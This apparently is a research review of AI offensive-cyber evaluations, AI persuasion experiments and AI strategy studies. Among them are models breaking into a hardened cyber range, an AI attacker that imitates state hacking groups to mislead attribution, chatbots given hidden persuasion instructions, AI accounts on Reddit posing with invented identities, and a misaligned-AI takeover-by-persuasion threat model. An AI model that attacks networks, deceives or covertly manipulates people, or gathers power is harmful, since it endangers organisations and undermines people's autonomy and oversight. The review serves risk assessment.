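### What Zero Energy left out

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network's protections included a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that automatically looked for malicious activity on each machine. The NCSC helped review the design.

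The network also lacked other protections. Nobody monitored the alerts, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features that worked badly in the simulation, and the machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected parts of the network more easily than AISI intended.

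AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Members of the public would find the models much less helpful with hacking. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the company that owns a model, or a government that takes it over, can turn its safeguards off, so the results without safeguards are more relevant for judging what the holder of an advanced AI could do.

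Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate against Zero Energy as low as 78%. All twelve runs attacked that same network, with the same mistake in its router, so they are weak evidence of what share of other networks the model could break into. Real networks are usually larger and more varied, and most use cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked. It also lacked the forgotten old machines and careless staff that real networks tend to have, which usually help an attacker.

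KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports the NCSC's view that Zero Energy does not prove AI can now reliably break into every well-defended organisation. The NCSC thinks it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its security standards. An attacker with many possible targets does not need a high success rate. At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs, and the attacker could do them all at once.

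### Tests on real software and hardware

Irregular, a company that tests the offensive abilities of AI models, avoided some of these problems by using real products. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it worked with OpenAI to set the model 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each had a goal that Irregular could verify, but no planted flaw or prepared route. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular also gave both models long attack scenarios and a set of shorter exercises.

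| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real products, "Easy" | 14% | 63% |
| Real products, "Medium" | 15% | 30% |
| Real products, "Hard" | 17% | 39% |
| Real products, "Elite" | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Exercises in finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Exercises in avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and its predictions evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models, so it is hard to tell how far the models are from solving an Elite challenge. They may need only a little more skill, or an ability they don't have at all.

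The model found several zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to the products' makers, in widely used products. One was in a common database program, and GPT-6 Astra turned it into a working attack that could run commands on the server. Another was in a component of a common web browser. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops a compromised component from reaching the rest of the computer. An attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox in an ordinary browser. Irregular is reporting all the flaws to the makers.

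Test results for these products largely carry over to real use, since companies use the same database that was tested. Doubt remains about the best-protected systems. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

This can be consistent with AISI's result, even though Zero Energy was a hardened network, because a network built from ordinary products according to good practice is probably easier to break into than the best-protected product on the market. OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability treats the two achievements separately. A model qualifies if it can build working zero-day attacks of every severity against many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.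 AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached this level, and a model could do so by meeting only the second condition.

Older tests can also make a model look better than it is. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws. When OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, the score fell to 39%. The model may have read about the older flaws during training, or the newer ones may have been harder. The lower score is the better guide to attacks on up-to-date software, where most of the old flaws have been fixed.

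### When somebody fights back

AISI's range had nobody to respond to an attack. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacking AI against a defending one. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or a smaller one made for security work. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, for instance by changing passwords and tightening firewalls, and then faced the attacker for about five and a half hours.

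The attacker won all ten experiments on a simulated company network, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. In all ten experiments on a simulated military network, the defender held out or the two sides reached a stalemate. Changing the defender's model did not change which side won, so the network seems to have mattered more than the defender.

The military result is weaker evidence for AI defence than it appears. Balassone and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 4 hours to take over a company-grade range and about 48 hours to take over a military-grade one. An attacker with five and a half hours might therefore have failed on the military network even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues reply that their attackers had no new approaches left and were repeating the same scans long before time ran out. But all 20 experiments had a defender,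 so there is no undefended run for comparison. In the earlier work, adding an AI defender cut attackers' success rates by between 0 and 55%.

The experimenters also have a commercial interest. Several of them work at Alias Robotics, which builds AI systems for cyberattack and defence. The smaller defending model is Alias Robotics' own, and the firm supplies it to governments. However, the results are unfavourable to that model, which lost all ten experiments on the company network. In eight of them, the attacker took control of the defender's security software.

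Both sides used models much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the same side might not win today. AISI could get a clearer answer by running Zero Energy with the same strong model attacking and defending, and again with no defender. Adding an experienced human security team would make the test more realistic.

For now, the best sign that defenders have a chance is the last row of Irregular's table. GPT-6 Astra was far better than its predecessor at getting into systems but no better at avoiding detection. NCSC likewise thinks that defenders could probably detect an attack like the one on Zero Energy. Defenders would still have to act on the alarm in time, and a median attack by GPT-6.2 Astra lasts about 15.5 hours, so one that began on Friday evening would be over by Saturday morning.

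Even defenders who detect an attack may not know who is behind it. Balassone and colleagues told their attacking AI to imitate five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. Across the ten successful attacks, 55 to 80% of the methods it used matched the published record of the group it was imitating. Investigators who relied on such records might blame the wrong country. Governments also have spies, intercepted messages and knowledge of who had a motive, but slow identification could still delay retaliation, and that delay might be enough for the attacker to win a decisive advantage.

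### Finding, fixing and installing

An AI that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the program. Coalfire's *Collapse of Enterprise Security Timelines* (2026) recounts Anthropic's April announcement that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days across every major operating system and web browser, some of them more than twenty years old. If the software's makers fix these flaws, attackers can't use them against an updated machine.

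Software makers are now fixing flaws at record rates. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says big companies fix hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The project behind Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month.

A patch only protects organisations that have installed it. In December 2026, NCSC advised organisations to patch the systems they expose to the internet "within hours (rather than days)", which suggests that many now take days or longer. By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed less than a day for its entire attack on Zero Energy. AI can help find flaws and write patches, but organisations still have to check that a patch won't break anything and choose when to restart their machines. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability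 patch wave’* (2026) tells organisations to prepare for updates that fix decades of neglected problems.

Faster attackers can leave customers exposed for longer, even if customers install patches as quickly as before. Suppose customers install a patch 14 days after its release, and attackers who study the patch need 10 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. The customers are exposed for 4 days. If AI cuts the attackers' 10 days to 1, the customers are exposed for 13. Sometimes attackers find the flaw first, so customers have no safe period. Jones (2026), of the security company Darktrace, reports that attacks often begin before anyone has published a warning.

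Costs may also favour attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a think-tank report on AI and cyber conflict, notes that defenders may not be able to afford the best AI for everything they own, while an attacker can afford it for one chosen part. But defenders can read their own source code, and a single repair by a software maker can protect millions of customers.

In early November 2026, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in newly discovered flaws, though Horne warned of a "real prospect" of one within months. This could be because patches and safeguards are working, because criminals are slow to adopt new tools, or because the most skilled intruders have not been caught. Someone seeking a decisive advantage would have good reason to stay hidden until they were ready to use it.

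Widespread bug-hunting makes such a plan harder to sustain. Suppose an attacker has 100 secret flaws, and other people independently find and fix 10% of the remaining ones each month. The attacker has about 53 left after six months and 28 after a year. New software brings new flaws, so the attacker can replenish the stockpile, but it loses value without regular additions. As with a broken cipher, the attacker would benefit more by using the flaws early to get inside many networks.

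### How long would a lead last?

Open-weight models put a rough limit on how long one company can keep a cyber capability to itself, because anyone can download them, run them privately and remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It performed about as well on short cyber tasks as a leading closed model released four months earlier, and got about as far on the practice networks as one released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

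The open models are also cheaper. A long run on a practice network cost about $85 with the comparable closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, cost $1.19 but didn't get as far.

At AISI's doubling time of five months, a lead of four to seven months means that the leader's AI can manage attacks 1.7 to 2.6 times as long as a follower's can. A lead of that size can determine whether an attack on a particular target succeeds. The three models that AISI tried on Zero Energy came out within about five months of one another, and the oldest failed every time while the other two succeeded in every completed run. A government with such a lead might be able to enter networks that its rivals could not, and would then have a few months to find whatever it wanted there.

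The gap might not stay at four to seven months. AISI measured it on models that matched the leading models of late 2025 and February 2026, which came before the large jump in April. AISI says the result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump as quickly. NCSC expects open models to reach a level comparable to the Astra models during 2027. A rival government with its own unpublished model could reach that level sooner.

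Defenders also need access to strong models. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that human experts cannot simply replace the new tools, so countries will need them to meet a basic standard of defence. Most countries would have to get them from a few foreign companies. A company or government that controlled the best model could therefore weaken its rivals without attacking them, by withholding the model and leaving them to defend against other attackers with older AI.

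The advice in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) depends much less on having the best AI. As KBY Technologies summarises it, organisations should disconnect anything that does not need to be on the internet, and replace or remove exposed systems that they cannot patch or monitor. They should also keep tested backups and practise responding to an attack. NCSC considers any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

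These measures are hardest for ordinary companies, which need to be online to do business, and easier for a few critical military systems. A rival's military systems probably matter more for a decisive advantage than its ordinary companies do. In all these tests, the attacker started with either a connection to the target network or the product itself. An attacker facing a system with no outside connection would first have to get a person or a device inside, which could take months however fast the AI works.

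## Persuasion: randomized experiments in surveys and in daily use

A hacker who cannot reach a disconnected computer might persuade somebody to plug a device into it. A persuasive enough AI could also win votes, donations and recruits, and so gain control of people as well as machines. Researchers have tested AI persuasion in randomized experiments with tens of thousands of people. In paid text conversations, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. But when researchers had a chatbot quietly argue with people who used it for everyday tasks, eight weeks of this changed opinions only about a tenth as much as one open argument did.

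### How to measure a change of mind

In a typical experiment, people rate how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them either to a conversation with a persuader or to a control conversation about something unrelated. Afterwards they rate the statement again. Suppose people start at 40 on average, and finish at 54 after talking to the persuader but at 41 after the control conversation. The persuader's effect is then 13 points, because ratings would have risen by one point anyway. Because assignment is random, the two groups differ only by chance in age, stubbornness and other traits.

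With a 13-point effect, everyone might have moved 13 points, or a few people might have moved much further while the rest did not move. The figure therefore does not mean that 13% of people switched sides.

Researchers who use other scales often give effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations would move somebody from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile, and an effect of 0.034 only to about the 51st.

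### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test of AI against human experts, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. Three of their four experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, all of which have since released stronger models. The researchers did not tell people whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

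The researchers tried hard to give the humans a chance. To find talented amateurs, they ran a three-week tournament of 1,154 people and kept the top 87. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. The debaters chose the questions they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

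| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

AI moved opinions by nearly 13 points. It was ahead of humans on all ten questions, and the best individual human was about four points behind. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

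Forty-three of the human debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person, and looked up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but they were only 1 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. They trailed the AI conversations in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it.

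Older research had found no such gap. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between AI and humans of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But their search ended in May 2025. Five of their twelve estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven of the twelve came from single messages instead of conversations. The results also varied widely between studies, and the model, topic and type of conversation together explained most of the variation. The two findings are compatible if AI became more persuasive than humans once newer models could argue back and forth.

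### More words, not better ones

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply and averaged 54 words, while the AI replied in under a second and averaged 294. To test whether speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words per reply. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

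The extra words probably helped by carrying more apparent facts. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. It did not seem to matter much whether the claims were true. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and people were almost unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

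*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Both mattered more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the listener. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

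The number of claims may not be the whole explanation, because slowing the AI down may also have given people more chance to think of objections than they had when they received 294 words at once. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes another possible cause. An AI wrote the replies in both groups, but people who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more as a result. They thought its opinion was fixed and saw little point in trying to change it. This cannot explain the AI's lead over the debaters, since nobody knew which partners were AIs. It might make AI more persuasive in ordinary use, but the evidence conflicts. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that a chatbot arguing about immigration was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an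 AI.

Reading speed limits how much a persuader can gain by writing more. The AI conversations lasted about 6.5 turns, and at 294 words a turn the AI wrote about 1,900 words. Reading them takes eight minutes at 240 words a minute. The slowed version wrote about 350 words. With five times as many words, the full-speed AI made three times as many claims and was about 4 points more persuasive. If tripling the claims again added another 4 points, the listener would have to read for 24 minutes. Most people would give up long before that, so a much more persuasive AI would need better claims, not just more of them.

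The claim that human professionals have already reached the limit of persuasion is wrong about text conversations as they actually happen, because AI beat the best humans by a clear margin. But at equal speed and length, AI did no better than coached champions, as one would expect if humans were already near the limit of what a given number of words can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's actual prediction was about humans working with AI, which the experiment did not test. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text. They also prevented the human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply, which may have slowed the humans down.

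### From opinions to donations and signatures

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

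In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that people may decide differently when more than a fraction of a pound is at stake. The firm's own figures support this objection, since its real donors gave about £36 each on average, roughly 36 times the largest gift possible in the experiment. The canvassers also had to work by text instead of speaking to people face to face, as they would on a doorstep.

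Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign petitions with their real names for causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

Of the eight strategies the AI used, giving people facts about the issue changed their opinions the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Mixing all the strategies increased signatures the most, by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

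An AI looking for followers might therefore do better to rouse its sympathisers than to convert its opponents. The result also implies that a persuader that used quick opinion ratings to improve its technique would learn to recite facts, and so would get fewer people to act than it could have.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to engage with an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion when people can talk about other things. They built a chatbot much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for the next eight weeks.

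The researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions about universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone, without conditions) for its conversations with 1,422 people. Whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two arguing against the person's existing view. The other 1,738 people used the chatbot without these instructions. The researchers assigned 632 of them to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey, and about 510 took part.

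| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in share supporting or not supporting $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views about it and it fits into conversations about jobs and money. They would therefore expect even less effect on a subject like abortion.

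The researchers paid participants to hold ten conversations a week with the chatbot, but after five weeks it had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to its daily news page and suggested economic topics on its home screen. Even so, 40% of that group finished the eight weeks without the chatbot ever mentioning it.

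Failing to reach people explains only part of the tenfold difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received the argument because of the instructions was 0.068 standard deviations. Failing to reach the others therefore halved the overall effect, but even for those it reached, the chatbot's argument was only about a fifth as persuasive as an open conversation. The chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income, in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open argument. Some people had also had weeks to forget the argument. People whose conversations offered the most openings received over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest but were no more persuaded, so more mentions did not seem to help.

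Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably persuade more people per conversation, but it would also be easier to catch. Outsiders could ask the chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers had become more political.

A determined company could improve on this experiment in some ways. The instructions were deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the model to persuade, although the 2025 experiments had found such training to be the most effective method. Even an effect of 1 percentage point among 100 million voters who used the same chatbot would be a million people, which could matter in a close election.

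### Getting people to listen

Political scientists divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because researchers pay participants to receive the message. Getting people to receive a message can be hard even with payment. Velez and colleagues offered it when they invited 4.97 million voters to enroll, and 4,423 did, fewer than one in a thousand.

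Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 10,417 people and found that chatbots were about as persuasive as videos by human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. Persuading a million voters would therefore cost $48 million to $74 million. A rich campaign could afford that, but Chen and colleagues doubt that it could find enough people willing to talk to a chatbot. Advertisements are much easier to scale up because people don't have to do anything to see them.

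Campaigns ran into this problem in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters and got replies from only 1.7% of them. At that rate, texting a million people would have brought 17,000 replies, and AI's lead over elite debaters would have been of little use with the other 983,000 people. If every conversation had worked as well as the open argument about basic income, the campaign would have gained about 3,600 supporters, some of whom would have returned to their earlier view before voting.

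Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, therefore argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and holding somebody's attention is the hard part. A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience, but people mostly use the chatbot for things other than politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American users' conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote.

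In other settings, people are less able or less likely to ignore attempts to persuade them. An employee has to read messages that seem to come from the boss, and someone who relies on an AI for company or medical advice may listen to it for hours. The experiments with voters are weak evidence of how much an AI could influence such people.

### The dispute over real-world effects

Clark (2026) gives the strongest reading of the laboratory results, calling them "definitive" in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*. Experiments during real election campaigns point the same way. Simon describes how researchers in the United States, Canada and Poland had people talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements do.

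Tadepalli accepts these findings but argues that they have not carried over to the real world. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence operations have not done well either. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, none of which had reached a real audience of any size.

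This evidence can rule out a huge effect but not a modest one. Polls miss by several points for many reasons, so an effect of half a point could not be detected within a four-point error. Most of the money also went on advertisements, whereas the AI's lead in the experiments came from long conversations. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, when the models were much weaker. Successful covert operations are also the least likely to be reported.

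Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. The review defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, starting movements and deceiving people. By that definition, it places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional, such as a salesperson or a diplomat. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch adds that software engineers, whose work AI does well, have adopted it very quickly, but people in jobs that depend on persuasion seem to use it no more than other office workers do. If AI could already do most of their work better than they can, they would probably have noticed and be using it more.

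Linch nevertheless expects AI to overtake the best human persuaders, perhaps soon. To do so, an AI would only have to be considerably better at politics than Bill Clinton or at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai. It would not need hypnosis or irresistible arguments.

The disagreement is partly about timing. If campaigns and companies have been slow to use a powerful tool, its effects should grow as they learn. If the obstacle is instead getting people's attention, better models will change little. A campaign could help settle this by having an AI text a random half of the voters on its list and then comparing turnout between the two halves. In the United States, public records show who voted, though not for whom.

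### How quickly could a persuader learn?

A rival trying to make its AI more persuasive could measure a brief change of opinion in minutes, but anyone seeking power needs supporters who are still loyal a year later. The follow-up surveys show how much of the initial effect is temporary.

| Conversation with an AI | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of social media (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | about 60% |
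| Immigration (Chen and colleagues) | 5 weeks | about 57% |
| British policy questions (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Donations to charity (Hackenburg and colleagues) | about 4.5 months | too small to detect |

These experiments covered different subjects, so the rows do not show a single effect declining over time. But in all of them, the effects faded substantially within weeks or months. In Hackenburg and colleagues' survey of September 2026, the AI's effect on the people who answered again fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, so AI still had a small lead.

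Lasting effects are slow to measure, and because they are smaller, measuring them also requires more participants. Measuring an effect of 1.9 points with the same relative precision as one of 12.9 points would require about 46 times as many. A persuader that waited ten months for each result could finish only one round of learning in a year, however many conversations it held at once.

It could learn much faster if the immediate effect reliably predicted the lasting one, because it could then work on the immediate effect and expect the lasting one to follow. Nobody has shown that this prediction is reliable, and in the petition experiments the quick measure pointed to the wrong strategy. Repeated conversations might also sustain an effect, but in the one long experiment so far, seven weekly surveys showed no sign that it was building up. The doses were very small, so a daily companion that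 argued openly might do better.

A persuader would benefit most from a large record of real conversations and their results. Hackenburg and colleagues are withholding most of their transcripts, partly because other people could use them to train persuasive models. A company with a popular chatbot can collect its own transcripts. It could compare what its AI said to millions of users last year with what those users say and do now, though it would have had to wait a year for the results.

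### Beyond a conversation with a stranger

Nearly all these experiments involve short, fairly honest conversations between strangers, in which the persuader can offer only words. People who want power do not limit themselves to such conversations. An AI might spend a year becoming one official's trusted adviser, and win over a few key people without persuading the public. No randomized experiment has tested this, and one would be hard to run because such people are few and would not volunteer.

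Researchers have barely tested deliberate deception either, for ethical reasons. The closest they have come is an experiment, described by Linch, in which researchers in Zurich secretly had AI accounts post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of real users. Some invented personal histories, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The experiment had no honest version for comparison, so nobody can tell how much the lies helped.

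*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that an AI might also influence its target's close allies, constituents and social media at the same time. In the experiments, people could close the chat and return to friends who had never spoken to the AI. If those friends heard the same claims from their own assistants, a false belief might last much longer than ten months. This would require one AI, or several working together, to serve a large part of the target's circle. People who used competing assistants might hear the other side.

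Offering people something they want may be the most important omission, because it is often the easiest way to persuade them. In *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026), Binder gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who became powerful in the US Senate in the 1950s although many senators disliked and distrusted him. He learned which committee seats, votes and campaign money each of them wanted, arranged exchanges that left them all better off, and collected favours in return. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could find far more such deals, without needing to lie or to write more persuasively than a human.

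People would also have less reason to resist these deals than to resist propaganda. Each person who accepts a deal gains from it, even if they would all prefer that the AI did not become so powerful. Anyone who refuses gives up the benefit and does almost nothing to stop others from accepting. Competition might limit the danger, since rival AIs could offer better terms, leaving each AI with a smaller share of the gains. Binder doubts that the competition would stay even, because an AI that was slightly better at finding deals could spend its profits on information and access to help it find more.

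## Strategy: games, simulated crises and forecasting contests

An AI that gained power by arranging deals would need a strategy for choosing which deals to make, with whom and in what order. Strategists can rarely test a decision in the real world and then undo it, so researchers study AI strategy through board games, simulated wars and companies, and contests in forecasting the news. AI plays board games far better than any human and roughly matches the best human forecasters. Its results in simulated crises and companies are more mixed, and their implications for real ones are less clear.

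### How AlphaZero taught itself chess

Self-play is training in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no human games and no advice. AlphaZero uses a neural network that looks at a position and estimates how promising each legal move is and who will probably win. Training repeats a short cycle:

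1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself. Before each move it explores hundreds of possible continuations, using the network's estimates to choose which ones to look at.
2. The game ends, and the rules determine who won.
3. The training process adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to what the search found and to the actual result.
4. The improved network plays the next game.

AlphaZero's first games of chess were almost random, but it played 44 million games in nine hours, about 1,400 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. In less than 24 hours, AlphaZero was the best chess player in the world, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted in Mind Matters' *Henry Kissinger on Why We Must Adapt to AI* (2019).

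This works because the rules never change and every game has a clear result, so a trial takes a fraction of a second and needs no human judge. Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that a program can also return to an earlier position and try a different move, which nobody can do in the real world. Chess players can also see every piece. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted by Mind Matters (2021), calls games "a very, very unusual thing".

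### Hidden cards and private promises

In poker, the best move depends on cards the player cannot see and on what the player would have done with other cards. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200. The opponent should always fold if the player bets only with strong cards, and always call if most of the bets are bluffs. If exactly a third of the bets are bluffs, an opponent who calls wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 the rest. Calling is then no better on average than folding, so the opponent cannot exploit how often the player bluffs.

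Programs can learn such mixtures through self-play. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. A two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss has a strategy that won't lose on average to anyone, as long as the players take turns going first, so a program that has found this strategy doesn't need to understand its opponent.

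That guarantee doesn't hold when several players can form alliances. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. A program that practised only with copies of itself might learn customs that human players don't share. Cicero, which Meta released in 2022, therefore learned to negotiate from records of tens of thousands of games between people. In 40 online games against 82 people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

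Cicero's result is very good, but far from AlphaZero's dominance. Cicero also depended on games that people had taken years to play. Getting more examples of human negotiation requires more people, whereas a company can generate as many chess games as it likes by computer.

### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, players place stones on a board to surround territory and each other's stones. Programs have beaten the best human players since 2016. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it played ordinary Go so badly that human amateurs could easily beat it.

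Its main trick was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Some of the same researchers later tried to repair the weakness, but new attacks beat every defence they tested.

KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself, but strong players almost never build such rings, so it had little practice with them. An AI strategist could have similar gaps, and nobody would know until an opponent found one. But the attacker had to play a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo to find its gap. A rival could do the same with an AI that anyone can download or rent, but would struggle to do so with one its owner kept secret.

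### Language models in simulated crises

Unlike AlphaZero, which can only play the games it trained on, a language model can take part in any crisis described to it in words, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play a war game with eight countries. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That year Max Lamparth and colleagues also compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario.

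Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, then ran longer games between three newer models. Each model led a nuclear-armed superpower. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and secretly chose what it would actually do. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move first.

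There were 21 games with 329 turns in all. Three of the games were between copies of the same model, and the wins in this table come from the other 18.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

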